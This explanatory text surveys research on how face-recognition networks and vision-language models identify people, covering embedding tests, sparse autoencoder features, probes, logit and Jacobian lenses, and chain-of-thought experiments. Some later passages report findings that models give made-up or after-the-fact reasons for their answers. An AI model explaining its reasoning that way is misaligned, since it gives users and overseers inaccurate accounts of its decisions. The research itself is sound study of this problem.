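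Because Holt resembles other leading men, a picture's high similarity to him could reflect either the type or the person. A more useful test compares the picture with him and with, say, 20 other actors of the same sex, age and colouring. If the cosine similarities with the other actors lie between 0.25 and 0.45, a score of 0.41 for Holt would suggest a type, while 0.70 would suggest something specific to him. The tester has to choose Holt before looking at the scores, since one of the 21 actors will always have the highest score.

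Another test is to compare prompts. If 3% of the pictures for "a leading man" match Holt, but 80% do when the prompt contains his name, the name adds something that the type does not. If only 4% match when his name is included, the name probably has much the same effect as "a leading man".

Neither comparison shows which features make viewers think of Holt, but truncation can help. An experimenter can take a generated face that people call Holt, move it step by step towards the average leading man, and ask new viewers at each step whom it resembles. If they stop naming Holt almost at once, the likeness depended on what distinguishes him from other leading men. If they still name him when the face is nearly average, they are responding to the type.

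The test would fail if Holt's face were very close to that average, as the face of a popular leading man may well be. Viewers would then keep naming him to the end whether the generator had learned his face or only the type. The experimenter would have to use a less typical actor or look for a feature the type lacks, such as a scar.

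## Whether a network's face code divides into parts that have names

A recognition network can give a generated picture a score of 0.70 against Holt and much lower scores against other leading men, even if nobody knows what the picture and Holt have in common. If the network's embedding divides into parts that have names, such as close-set eyebrows, someone can find out with enough work by identifying and listing those parts. But if the network spreads a man's identity over hundreds of parts that match no word, any description will leave most of it out.

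### Sixteen numbers out of 512

The obvious parts to examine are the separate numbers in the embedding. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, examined them in a network that produces 512 numbers per face, using about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people. They removed most of the numbers at random and tested how well the rest could tell people apart. They measured the chance that two photographs of one person score as more alike than two photographs of different people, so guessing would give 0.5.

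Using all 512 numbers gave a score of almost 1. Using sixteen gave 0.95, four gave 0.80, and even two gave 0.72. It made little difference which numbers the researchers kept. The numbers were also almost uncorrelated, so they were not redundant.

On average, identity accounted for 69% of the variation in each of the 512 numbers in the network's face code, while gender accounted for 0.45% and camera angle for 0.2%. No single number stood for "male" or "seen from the side", but a program that used all 512 got the gender right 91% of the time and the camera angle to within about 7 degrees. *A specialized face-processing network* (2015) describes a similar arrangement in a model of the face areas of a monkey's brain, where each unit helps to encode many identities.

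The separate numbers in a face code need not mean anything, because rotating the code changes them without affecting recognition. Suppose a network used only two numbers, one for beards and one for glasses. A man with just a beard would be (1, 0) and a man with just glasses (0, 1). Now draw each pair as an arrow from (0, 0) and turn both arrows by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The angle between them stays the same, so their cosine similarity does too, and the network recognises people exactly as well. But when the first man shaves, both of his numbers change instead of just the first. Training does not favour the version that a reader could understand.

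Beards still have their own direction in the turned version, though no longer their own number. Parde and colleagues therefore looked for meaningful directions, using a standard method that finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They found that the network kept different kinds of information apart in different directions, though not in separate numbers. Most of the information about identity lay in roughly the first 150 directions. Information about gender was strongest between about 150 and 200, with some in the first ten, and information about camera angle came after 200.

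### A dictionary of features

That method can find at most 512 directions in a list of 512 numbers, because it requires them all to be at right angles to one another. Faces may differ in many more than 512 ways. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks fit in the extra features by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles, which makes the features interfere with one another a little.

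A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that looks for these extra directions. It rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Each feature is an arrow in the same space as the embedding. For a given face, the autoencoder gives most features a strength of zero and a few a positive strength, then multiplies each arrow by its strength and adds up the results. Leaving out a constant term,

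rebuilt embedding = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …,

where the *d*s are the arrows and the *z*s are the strengths. The generated portrait's embedding (2, 2, 1), for example, might become 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1), with every other feature at zero.

Training adjusts the arrows, and the rule for setting the strengths, until the rebuilt embeddings come close to the originals. No one tells the autoencoder which concepts, such as beards, to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why the features might still make sense. A large collection of pictures contains many concepts, but any one picture contains only a few, so an autoencoder that has to describe each picture with a few features may learn features that match concepts. Most of this work concerns language models, but *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates* (2024) applied one version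 of the method to face embeddings.

### Looking for "bald"

Todorov and colleagues built SCOUT to find features that match a description and then change them. They tried it on four recognition networks that each produce 512 numbers per face. Their main example is baldness.

They first trained an autoencoder for each network on the embeddings of about 17 million photographs. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 8,192 features, about 32 of which were active for a typical face.

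To find a feature for baldness, they used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a phrase. CLIP compared the photographs with phrases such as "hairless head" and "thick hair", and the researchers took the 1,024 pictures that seemed most bald and the 1,024 that seemed least bald. A feature's *selectivity* is

share of bald pictures that activate it − share of other pictures that activate it.

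If a feature is active in 900 of the bald pictures and 20 of the others, its selectivity is 0.88 − 0.02, or 0.86. The researchers kept the ten features with the highest selectivity.

A feature for old men could also do well on this measure, since old men are often bald, so the researchers added an agreement check. For each of the ten features, they collected the pictures that activated it most strongly, 10,000 in all and each of a different person. They kept the feature only if CLIP classed at least 80% of these pictures as bald. A feature for old men would probably fail, because many of its pictures would show old men with hair.

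The next stage makes the feature visible. A decoder, which is a network that draws a face from an embedding, gives the researchers a picture to look at. Finally, they intervene by adding some of the feature to a person's embedding:

new embedding = (*x* + α*d*) / length of (*x* + α*d*).

Here *x* is the original embedding and *d* is the feature's arrow, both of length 1. The strength of the change is α, and the division brings the new embedding back to length 1. With α at 0.4, CLIP's average baldness score for 100 decoded faces rose by 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the recognition network.

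The researchers used different phrases for this final scoring than for picking the feature. But they used CLIP for both steps, so if it confuses baldness with a high forehead, the feature could pass every stage with the wrong name. The decoder is a less likely source of error. For one of the recognition networks, the researchers tried four other concepts with two different decoders, and the faces changed in the same direction with both.

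### Bald, but still the same man

An edit like this is useful only if the network still recognises the person. To test this, Todorov and colleagues took pairs of photographs of the same person and changed the embedding of one photograph by adding each feature in the dictionary in turn, with α at 1. The system used a lenient threshold, at which it wrongly accepted 1% of different-person pairs.

The largest increase in the false non-match rate from adding a single feature, on any network, was from 0.23% to 0.73%. In 3,000 same-person pairs, this would mean 22 wrong rejections instead of 7. On average, adding a feature brought the rate to between 0.41% and 0.43%.

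Todorov and colleagues present these figures as a success in editing. The figures also suggest, though the researchers do not draw this conclusion, that the features with names are mostly not the ones that carry identity. If the network still recognises a man after his embedding is edited to make him bald, it cannot be relying much on baldness to recognise him, and the same may be true of smiles, glasses and hats.

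This inference may be right, but the test is poor evidence for it. The researchers added unnamed features as well as named ones, and none of them did much harm. By the same reasoning, none of the 8,192 features would carry identity, although together they make up most of the embedding.

The geometry explains why every added feature looks harmless. Suppose the embeddings of two photographs of Holt have a similarity of 0.6, and someone adds to one of them a feature at right angles to both. With α at 1, the changed embedding has length √2 before it is divided by its length, so the similarity falls to 0.6/√2, or 0.42. If the threshold is 0.2, the pair still matches. Any feature unrelated to Holt would have the same effect, whether or not it helps to identify somebody else.

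The test also only adds features and never removes ones a face already has. Removing just one would probably have little effect. If an embedding consists of 32 equally strong features at right angles, removing one leaves a similarity of √(31/32), or 0.98, with the original. Lowering the similarity to 0.71 would take removing sixteen. To find out whether the named features carry identity, researchers would have to remove them in groups.

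The results of Parde and colleagues support the inference more directly, because gender and camera angle, which both have names, lay mostly outside the directions that best separated people. But they studied only those two attributes, in one network. SCOUT's results suggest that some named attributes are more closely tied to identity than others. On a set of celebrity portraits, the strongest edit for baldness raised CLIP's score by 0.92, and the edited embedding had a similarity of 0.91 to the original. The strongest edit for "East Asian" raised the score by only 0.53, and the similarity fell to 0.76. This is plausible, since a change of apparent ancestry usually means a different person and hair loss does not.

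### What people could name

*FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025) starts with features and tries to name them, the reverse of SCOUT, which starts with a word and looks for a feature. The two projects are not independent, since their researchers come largely from the same group in Ljubljana. For *FaceMINT*, the researchers trained several kinds of autoencoder on two recognition networks, AdaFace and SwinFace. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, too many to inspect, so they sampled 200 from each. Two examiners separately studied up to 256 of the pictures that activated a feature most strongly, and they labelled it only if they agreed on what the pictures had in common.

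The researchers then showed the pictures for 11 of the labelled features to 89 people, who described in their own words what they saw. These are some of the results:

| Researchers' label | Share of people who gave a similar description |
|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | 99% |
| Infants | 98% |
| Bald white men | 98% |
| Mouth obstructed | 96% |
| Overweight | 60% |
| Squinting | 25% |
| Red cheeks | 19% |
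| Large forehead | 17% |

People readily agreed about kinds of person and things that cover the face, but much less about the shape or colour of part of a face, which someone would need to tell one bald white man from another. None of the 16 published labels mentions lips or eyebrows, although people rely heavily on both.

This fits the idea that names mostly apply to types, but the method favoured that result. Rot and colleagues sampled features that were active in hundreds or thousands of pictures and rejected any that responded to only one person. SCOUT's agreement check has a similar effect, because it requires pictures of 10,000 different people.

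A combination of features could easily belong to only one person even if many people share each feature, because there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to choose 32 features from 8,192. Someone who believes that faces can be put into words could therefore accept that every named feature describes a type, and still argue that enough of these features together identify one person.

Some of the features that Rot and colleagues rejected responded to a single person in the photographs. The researchers set these aside as a sign that the system had memorised its training data. In these cases, identity does seem to sit in one part that has a name. But if the name is "Holt", Tom can't learn from it what to look for.

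A feature with a general label may also respond partly to what the label describes and partly to one person who appears often in the collection. Of the 256 pictures that most strongly activated the "dark hair" feature, 106 showed the same individual. For the feature labelled "bindi", the dot that some Indian women wear on the forehead, the figure was 92.

### How many names a face would need

Even if every feature had a good name, a description would have to choose between being short and being complete. Todorov and colleagues report how closely the rebuilt embeddings matched the originals in both projects:

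| Autoencoder | Features in the dictionary | Active for a typical face | Cosine similarity of rebuilt and original embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT, four networks | 8,192 | about 32 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| FaceMINT, SwinFace | 65,536 | 200 | 1.0000 |
| FaceMINT, AdaFace | 65,536 | 400 | 0.9998 |

The square of the similarity gives the share of an embedding's squared length that lies in the rebuilt direction. For SCOUT this share is between 59% and 69%, so the description leaves out at least three-tenths of the squared length. Todorov and colleagues accept this because they wanted a compact dictionary to search, not an exact copy. FaceMINT leaves out almost nothing, but it describes a list of 512 numbers with up to 400 strengths, plus a note of which features they belong to. That is too long to be a useful summary, since even thirty named features would be hard to weigh at a glance.

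The missing part may not matter much for recognition. Parde and colleagues could discard 496 of their 512 numbers and still tell people apart fairly well, so an embedding rebuilt from 32 features might also match the right person. Anyone with the autoencoder could check this by rebuilding all the embeddings in a standard test and measuring the error rates again. If the rates hardly changed, 32 features would be enough to identify people, and the remaining task would be to name those features.

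### When the picture changes

To test their labels, Rot and colleagues edited photographs. They removed beards, baseball caps, glasses and bindis, and gave hair to bald men. Each time the corresponding feature became much weaker or switched off, which is good evidence that it responds to what its label describes. The network also still matched the edited picture with the original. But its embedding had moved a long way:

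| Change to the photograph | Average cosine similarity with the original |
|---|---|
| Glasses removed | 0.88 |
| Hair added | 0.75 |
| Beard removed | 0.73 |
| Baseball cap removed | 0.68 |
| Bindi removed | 0.58 |

Rot and colleagues think that in most cases the edit switched off only the named feature, because the number of active features fell by about one. However, the autoencoder they used for beards, caps and bindis had between about 940 and 943 active features for almost every picture, whoever it showed. Since the count barely differs even between pictures of different people, it cannot show that the same features stayed active after an edit.

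The size of the change also suggests that other features were involved. When the bindi disappeared, the strength of its feature fell from 1.73 to 0.39. If the feature's arrow has length 1, this drop would turn an embedding of length 24.8, the average for these pictures, by about 3 degrees. But a similarity of 0.58 means a turn of about 55 degrees. Unless the arrow is far longer than 1, most of the turn came from features other than the one called "bindi". The editing may have caused some of it, if it altered more than the dot.

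Todorov and colleagues found a similar gap. Adding the "bald" feature directly left a similarity of 0.91, but the similarity fell to 0.49 and 0.55 when two image-editing programs made people in photographs bald to about the same degree. These programs change other details too, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Still, the "bald" feature seems to be enough for a decoder to draw a bald head, but not to capture everything baldness does to the embedding. The name is right, but someone relying on it would underestimate how much a shaved head affects the match.

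Older networks could depend heavily on features with ordinary names. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, studied Google's FaceNet by generating many pictures that fit the same internal code. Features that stayed the same across the pictures were those FaceNet had kept at that stage, and it had discarded the rest. The pose varied more in the later stages, as it should in face recognition, but the glasses remained at every stage. The researchers then changed one attribute of a picture at a time, including hair colour, beard, age and smile. Changing the gender or glasses moved FaceNet's embedding especially far, and they suggest that it may fail to recognise people who put on glasses.

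FaceNet used at least two named features, one a sensible cue to identity and the other a poor one, so the claim that named features carry no identity is too strong. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that the features named so far account for only part of what changes an embedding.

### Another run, another dictionary

All these names belong to features in a particular autoencoder, and another one trained on the same embeddings might find different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this is likely. In the toy embedding, for example, one autoencoder splits the portrait's (2, 2, 1) into 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1), and another could split it into 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 0). Both use two features and rebuild the embedding exactly, but if (1, 1, 0) responds to close-set eyebrows, the second autoencoder has no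 such feature.

Even with an agreed dictionary, the description of the embeddings may not be unique. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries there are always two ways to assign strengths to the features that rebuild the embeddings equally well but activate different features. They show that the description becomes nearly unique if, among other conditions, features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions. They also propose a modified autoencoder that gives more consistent results.

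SCOUT's directions are fairly distinct on average. The average absolute cosine similarity between two of them is 0.05 or 0.06, compared with about 0.035 for random directions in 512 dimensions. But with more than 33 million pairs, a few hundred near-duplicate pairs would barely change the average, and they could still make it arbitrary whether a face counts as "bald" or as "shaved head".

Rot and colleagues found many of the same concepts in AdaFace and SwinFace, which have different designs and were trained on different photographs. This is some evidence that the concepts are stable across networks. SCOUT found a feature for baldness in all four of its networks, but this is weaker evidence, because the researchers looked for baldness each time and could have found it even if the four dictionaries were otherwise unrelated.

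Anyone who searches thousands of features will also find some that seem to fit by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) checked for such chance matches in a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. For each of the 512 most active features, he made a decoy that was related to the other features in the same way but had no connection of its own with whether a review was favourable. A feature passed if it was enough better than its decoy at predicting whether a review was favourable. He set the threshold so that, on average, no more than 10% of the features that passed should be false findings, and 129 passed.

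Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three-quarters are noise or accidental correlations is too strong, because a feature that responds to the names of actors could be real and still fail if it does not help predict the verdict. Chance is also unlikely to explain SCOUT's best features. If the pictures were independent, with 1,024 in each group, the highest selectivity among 8,192 useless features would be only about 0.1. Chance patterns are more likely to mislead when someone thinks of a label after looking at a few dozen faces, so it helps that Rot and colleagues consulted 89 people and edited the photographs.

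A feature can be real and stable but not the one a researcher needs. Peng and colleagues describe a study of 113 yes-or-no questions about text, in which programs using autoencoder features did no better than programs using the language model's original numbers. They argue that autoencoders are most useful when researchers do not yet know which concept they are looking for. SCOUT can find a cue such as "bald" only if somebody thinks of it first. FaceMINT can turn up a cue that nobody has thought of, but a person then has to recognise it among 256 photographs.

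Researchers could help resolve the dispute by training several autoencoders on the same network and keeping only the features that appear in all of them. They could then remove the named features from every embedding and compare the rise in errors with the rise after removing unnamed features that make up an equal share of the embedding. A similar rise would mean that named features contribute more to recognising a person than the present lists suggest. If the network still recognised Holt without them, it would be using information that nobody has yet put into words.

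## Whether a model that names a face can say how it did so

A recognition network outputs only a score, so people have to describe what it responds to. A vision-language model can give its own explanation, such as its remark about Holt's strong jaw. But it learned to write from texts by people, who often give reasons like Clara's, so it could produce the same explanation however it arrived at the name.

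### One question, three ways of answering

The face-matching test by Shahgir and colleagues shows how much of a model's internal information about a face reaches its written answers. For each reference picture, the model chose from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The faces were of celebrities, such as Bruce Lee and the basketball player Yao Ming, or invented men. For each man, the researchers gave one picture to Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 and asked for four new ones with different poses, lighting, clothes and hairstyles. They counted a celebrity as known if the model could name him in at least one of the four new pictures.

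The researchers obtained answers in three ways. For a direct answer, they began the model's reply with "The correct answer is (", so that it had to continue with a letter. For a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, they asked it to think step by step. The third method, a *representation probe*, takes an answer from the model's internal states instead of its text. A model processes a picture in successive stages, called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each patch of the picture. The probe compares the reference face's lists with those of the four options and picks the most similar option.

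The researchers used three sizes of Qwen3VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two of Google's Gemma3. The size in each model's name is its approximate number of weights, in billions.

| Model | Faces | Direct | Chain of thought | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | known | 77.1% | 59.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | invented | 41.1% | 37.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | known | 84.2% | 83.2% | 93.2% |
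| Qwen3VL-4B | invented | 56.9% | 55.7% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | known | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | invented | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | known | 49.8% | 52.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | invented | 32.4% | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | known | 50.4% | 48.6% | 51.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | invented | 36.5% | 34.2% | 42.1% |

With invented faces, the smallest Qwen model answered correctly 41.1% of the time, although a simple comparison of its internal numbers was right 70.8% of the time. Shahgir and colleagues think this happens because models learn to compare things by naming them. If a model recognizes "Bruce Lee" in two pictures, it can match the names without comparing the faces, but it can't do this with an invented face, which has no name.

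### Whether the missing name is to blame

The probe was also more accurate for known faces, so the models had more information about them. Part of the reason may be that the image generator, which was probably trained on many photographs of Bruce Lee, draws him more consistently than a man it has only one picture of. Using the same generator for everyone does not remove that difference.

In the largest Qwen model, the extra gap for invented faces almost disappears. The probe beat the better of the two written results by 7.6 points for known faces and 8.4 for invented ones. One can allow for the unequal information by calculating how much of the probe's advantage over guessing the written answers achieve:

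(better written accuracy − 25) / (probe accuracy − 25).

For the smallest Qwen model, this ratio is 52.1/72.2, or 72%, for known faces and 16.1/45.8, or 35%, for invented ones. For the largest, it is 89% and 83%. For Gemma3-12B, however, it is 95% for known faces and only 67% for invented ones, so the difference does not disappear in every larger model.

The sample is also narrow. The researchers used only East Asian men, both to stop the models from relying on gender or ethnicity and because the models recognised celebrities from this group more consistently than those from other groups. Each model knew only 8 to 11 of the celebrities, and six of the eight known to Gemma3-12B belonged to one band, BTS. The researchers also reported the probe's accuracy at whichever layer gave the best result, which biases that figure upward.

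Their tests with photographs of objects give better support to the idea that names matter. A model had to find the same spot on two bicycles, for example. Some spots have common names, such as the pedal, and others don't, such as the joint between two particular tubes. For the largest Qwen model, the probe was more accurate than the written answers by 3.3 percentage points on the named spots and 13.7 on the unnamed ones. Each kind had more than 11,000 questions, and the probe's accuracy on the two kinds was fairly close, at 68.6% and 61.6%.

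### A name at layer 34

Shahgir and colleagues also looked for names inside the models. At its last layer, a model converts its numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion at an earlier layer and shows which word scores highest there. Suppose a patch of Holt's portrait has the numbers (3, 1) at some layer, and the conversion table lists "Holt" as (2, 0) and "and" as (0, 2). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives "Holt" a score of 6 and "and" a score of 2, so the lens shows "Holt".

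The researchers applied this lens to Gemma3-12B as it processed a picture of the BTS singer Jungkook. Up to about layer 30, the lens showed unrelated words such as "and" or "in". At about layer 34 it showed "Jungkook", and in deeper layers "BTS". With a drawing of a star, approximate descriptions such as "pointed" and "triangle" appeared just before "star". This descriptive stage was less pronounced for the face.

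To check for a wider pattern, they collected the words that the lens gave for each face and measured how different the sets were:

distance = 1 − (words in both sets / words in either set).

If the words for one face are "eye", "nose" and "Jungkook" and the words for another are "eye", "nose" and "Jackie", the faces share two of the four distinct words, and the distance is 0.5. If the words for two invented faces are both "eye", "nose" and "hair", the distance is 0. Known faces had larger distances than invented ones in both Gemma3-12B and the largest Qwen model.

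So a name can appear inside a model with little sign of a description leading up to it, but this is only weak evidence that no description exists. The conversion table fits the last layer, so the lens often misses information in earlier layers, and the researchers recorded only the highest-scoring word for each patch. Information about eyebrows might have been present in a form the lens could not translate.

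### Learning to match without learning a name

If a missing name causes the trouble, supplying one should help. To test this, Shahgir and colleagues trained the smaller model of each family to name ten random scribbles, using ordinary nouns such as "brick", people's names such as "Mary", or meaningless strings such as "5F1FT3". The training didn't include comparing two pictures. They then tested the models on matching the scribbles across pictures.

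| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0% | 50.5% |
| People's names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of celebrities with invented men, because the researchers chose which shapes had names. But the probe's accuracy also rose after the training, so the models had evidently learned to distinguish the scribbles better internally. Some of the improvement may have come from that instead of the names.

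Names turned out to be unnecessary. The researchers trained fresh copies of the two models on 1,000 pairs of pictures, telling them which scribbles matched but not what any of them was called. The Qwen model then matched 98.7% of new scribbles of the same complexity, and 99.4% of small mazes, which it had never seen in training. It also improved at faces, from 41.1% to 60.4% for invented men and from 77.1% to 89.8% for celebrities, although the extra training included no faces and taught it no words for what distinguishes them.

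Even so, 60.4% is below the probe's 70.8%, and the probe can use only the information the model has captured. Dedicated face networks capture more. Li and Shi (2026), in *Parametric Multimodal User Memory*, tested recognition of 20 people across photographs taken at different ages. A vision-language model's internal numbers for the photographs identified the right person 54% of the time, compared with 81% for ArcFace, a dedicated face network, and a better vocabulary would not make up for this difference.

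Li and Shi recommend dividing the work. A vision-language model finds the person the user means in a group photograph, ArcFace identifies the face, and a language model receives a marker for that person. In scenes with two people, ArcFace picked out the intended person 5% of the time when given the whole picture, while the combination did so 96% of the time.

In a system like this, the part that writes the answer never receives the details that ArcFace used. If someone asked how the system recognized Holt, a vision-language model could analyze the photograph again and mention his jaw, but his jaw might have had nothing to do with how ArcFace identified him.

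### When reasoning in words makes matching worse

People can find a face harder to recognise after describing it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether written reasoning has a similar effect on models. They generated 500 problems, each with a reference face and five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. All the faces in a problem matched in race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type.

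All six models did worse after a chain of thought. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0% to 54.6%, and Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%. The other two models did worse than guessing even without reasoning, because they often answered that all the pictures showed the same person. One of these two dropped so little that the change could be due to chance.

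Liu and colleagues designed the task to make it hard to pick out the right face from a description in words. If a model writes that the woman has long, wavy brown hair, that is true of every option. But they also found a loss in performance in an easier version, where the options did not have to fit the same description, and in a test that asked only whether two pictures showed the same person.

The resemblance to people may be superficial. Describing the robber might disturb a witness's memory, but these models still had the pictures while they wrote. It is more likely that the model gives too much weight to its own description when it chooses, but the experiment did not test this. Liu and colleagues do not claim that models and people work the same way.

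These models date from 2024, and the results for newer ones are milder. In tests by Shahgir and colleagues, reasoning reduced accuracy on invented faces in all five models, but only by 0.5 to 3.7 points. The largest loss was on known faces, where the smallest Qwen model fell from 77.1% to 59.2%. This is some evidence against the theory that models match faces by name, because writing the names down should have made matching easier.

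Another of Liu and colleagues' tasks helps to explain such losses. People can learn to recognise strings of letters that follow hidden rules without being able to state the rules. The researchers gave models 15 such strings and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% of the time after reasoning. The rules can be stated exactly, since a program used them to produce the strings, so GPT-4o's loss of accuracy shows that it failed to find the right words, and the same may be true of faces.

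### Clues that bring a name to mind

Written reasoning can also help a model name what it sees. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied four models that reason at length before answering, using pictures of people, buildings, paintings and other subjects. One painting shows two bearded men in robes. That description fits many people, but the keys beside one of the men are a traditional sign of Saint Peter.

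The researchers chose questions that a model got right in some but not all of eight attempts, so it must have known the answer. They took a failed attempt, cut it off just before the first wrong name, inserted a sentence into the reasoning, and let the model continue. A clue such as the keys raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1. The clue still added 7.2 points when inserted just after the wrong name, but the description did not help there.

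This shows that words in a chain of thought can affect which name a model gives, but not that models normally recognise things from such clues. The researchers had kept only clues from which another model could name the subject without seeing the picture, so it is not surprising that the clues worked.

A face may offer no clue of that kind. Holt's close-set eyebrows help people recognise him, but nobody could name him from the words "close-set eyebrows" alone, so the eyebrows would have failed the test that the keys passed.

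Min and colleagues then rewarded two models during training for mentioning suitable clues. The smaller model's average accuracy on three recognition tests rose from 32.6% to 34.5%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 33.8%, so the reward for clues added 0.7 percentage points.

### Whether the stated reason did any work

Shahgir and colleagues give an example of a model seemingly making up a reason. Before its extra training, the smallest Qwen model wrote that the reference scribble had an upward-pointing "roof-like" structure and that only option B shared it. The researchers call such descriptions hallucinated and say they mislead the model.

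After learning the names, the model wrote that the reference was a stack of bricks and chose the option it also called a stack of bricks. The researchers think it was matching by name, so this part of the explanation may be accurate. But the model added that the object was "a rectangular block with a roof", which doesn't describe a scribble. It apparently took that description from the meaning of the word "brick".

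Such mismatches also occur in tasks without pictures. According to *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), earlier research found that the reasoning a model writes is often not what produced its answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models answering multiple-choice questions about what people believe or intend often worked backwards, looking for a way to justify one of the options. They were less easily misled when they had to reason first and compare their conclusion with the options afterwards. A model can take the same shortcut on a face-matching test with four options by settling on a face and then finding a nose that seems to match.

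Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic provide evidence about where a model's statements come from, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They improved on the logit lens, which reads an early layer as if it used the same code as the last one. If *h* is a layer's list of numbers and *U* is the table that converts the last layer's numbers into word scores, then, leaving out some rescaling,

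logit lens: scores = *U* × *h*

Jacobian lens: scores = *U* × *J* × *h*.

The researchers calculated *J*, which translates between the layers, by measuring how small changes at the earlier layer affect the last layer and averaging the results over 1,000 texts. The new lens therefore shows which words the earlier layer's contents make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

Researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

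They then checked whether other internal information about a concept could also change the answer. They obtained a pattern for each concept without using the lens, and split it into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the pattern's variation. The researchers swapped each part separately, keeping the two changes equally large. Swapping the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The model's answers therefore depended on a small part of its internal information. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), this part can hold a few dozen concepts at a time.

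Changing the model's internal state changed its report, which counts against the idea that a model invents everything it writes about itself after the fact. But reporting a choice is easier than explaining it. The model correctly reported that it had picked soccer, but it wasn't asked to explain why. The lens is also limited to concepts that match a single token, usually a word or part of one, so it could miss an unnamed difference between two faces.

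A further experiment shows that a model's statements can differ from what it does. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the readable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Face matching might work similarly, relying on detailed information about the picture while the stated reason comes from the part that the model can report. This is an inference, since these experiments used text.

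Asking a model about silent information can enable the model to report it. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke its own lines at about the right place, though the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model gave the correct length. A model might likewise be able to report the gap between Holt's eyebrows if asked, but a correct answer wouldn't show whether it had used the gap to name him.

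Written reasoning helps a model with some tasks. When the researchers suppressed the readable part of the model's internal state, its scores on mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. In arithmetic, the text can store an intermediate result that the model needs for the next step. Writing "a strong jaw" is much less useful for identifying Holt, because the description fits so many other men.

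The model may even get the phrase from the name. In Gemma3-12B, the name of Jungkook's band appeared after his own name, and the Qwen model seems to have given its scribble a roof because it had learned to call the scribble a brick. If newspapers often mention Holt's jaw, a model that has already identified him could give his jaw as the reason without having used it to recognize him.

A researcher could test this by having a model name Holt. Just before the model explains why, the researcher would replace its internal pattern for his name with the pattern for an actor famous for his smile. The picture would stay the same. If the model cited the smile, its reason would have come from what it had learned about the actor. If it still cited the jaw, its reason would probably depend on the picture, though the model might not have used the jaw to identify him.

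## How a proposed explanation is tested

Clara's remark about the jaw was wrong, even though it sounded right and helped Tom. To catch a mistake like hers, researchers can test whether an explanation lets people predict a judge's answers, and whether changing the feature it names changes those answers. They can also teach the explanation to people who couldn't do the task and see whether they improve, or check whether two judges who give the same answers rely on the same features. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

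### Predicting what a network will answer

If an explanation of a network is right, people who have been given it should predict the network's answers to new pictures better than people who haven't. The comparison matters because many answers are easy to predict without any explanation. Suppose everyone can predict 90 answers out of 100, and on the ten hard ones people with the explanation get eight right and people without it get two. Their totals, 98 and 92, are close even though the explanation helped a lot on the hard ones. The test therefore needs many pictures that the network gets wrong, or for which the explanation and common sense lead to different predictions.

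Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants came close to taking such a test. They learned to tell which altered face the network rated as more likely to be detained, but they learned from pictures, not from a description. More often, researchers offer a saliency map or a *feature visualisation*. For the latter, a program starts with noise or an ordinary picture and changes it step by step to raise one of the network's outputs as far as possible.

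Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used both methods on a network that tells men's eyes from women's in photographs of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors cannot do this. The saliency maps mainly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but did not show which features of these structures mattered. The visualisations were more specific, adding vessel-like tubes and giving the optic disc sharper edges and more contrast when the program made an eye more "male", and fading the disc when it made an eye more "female".

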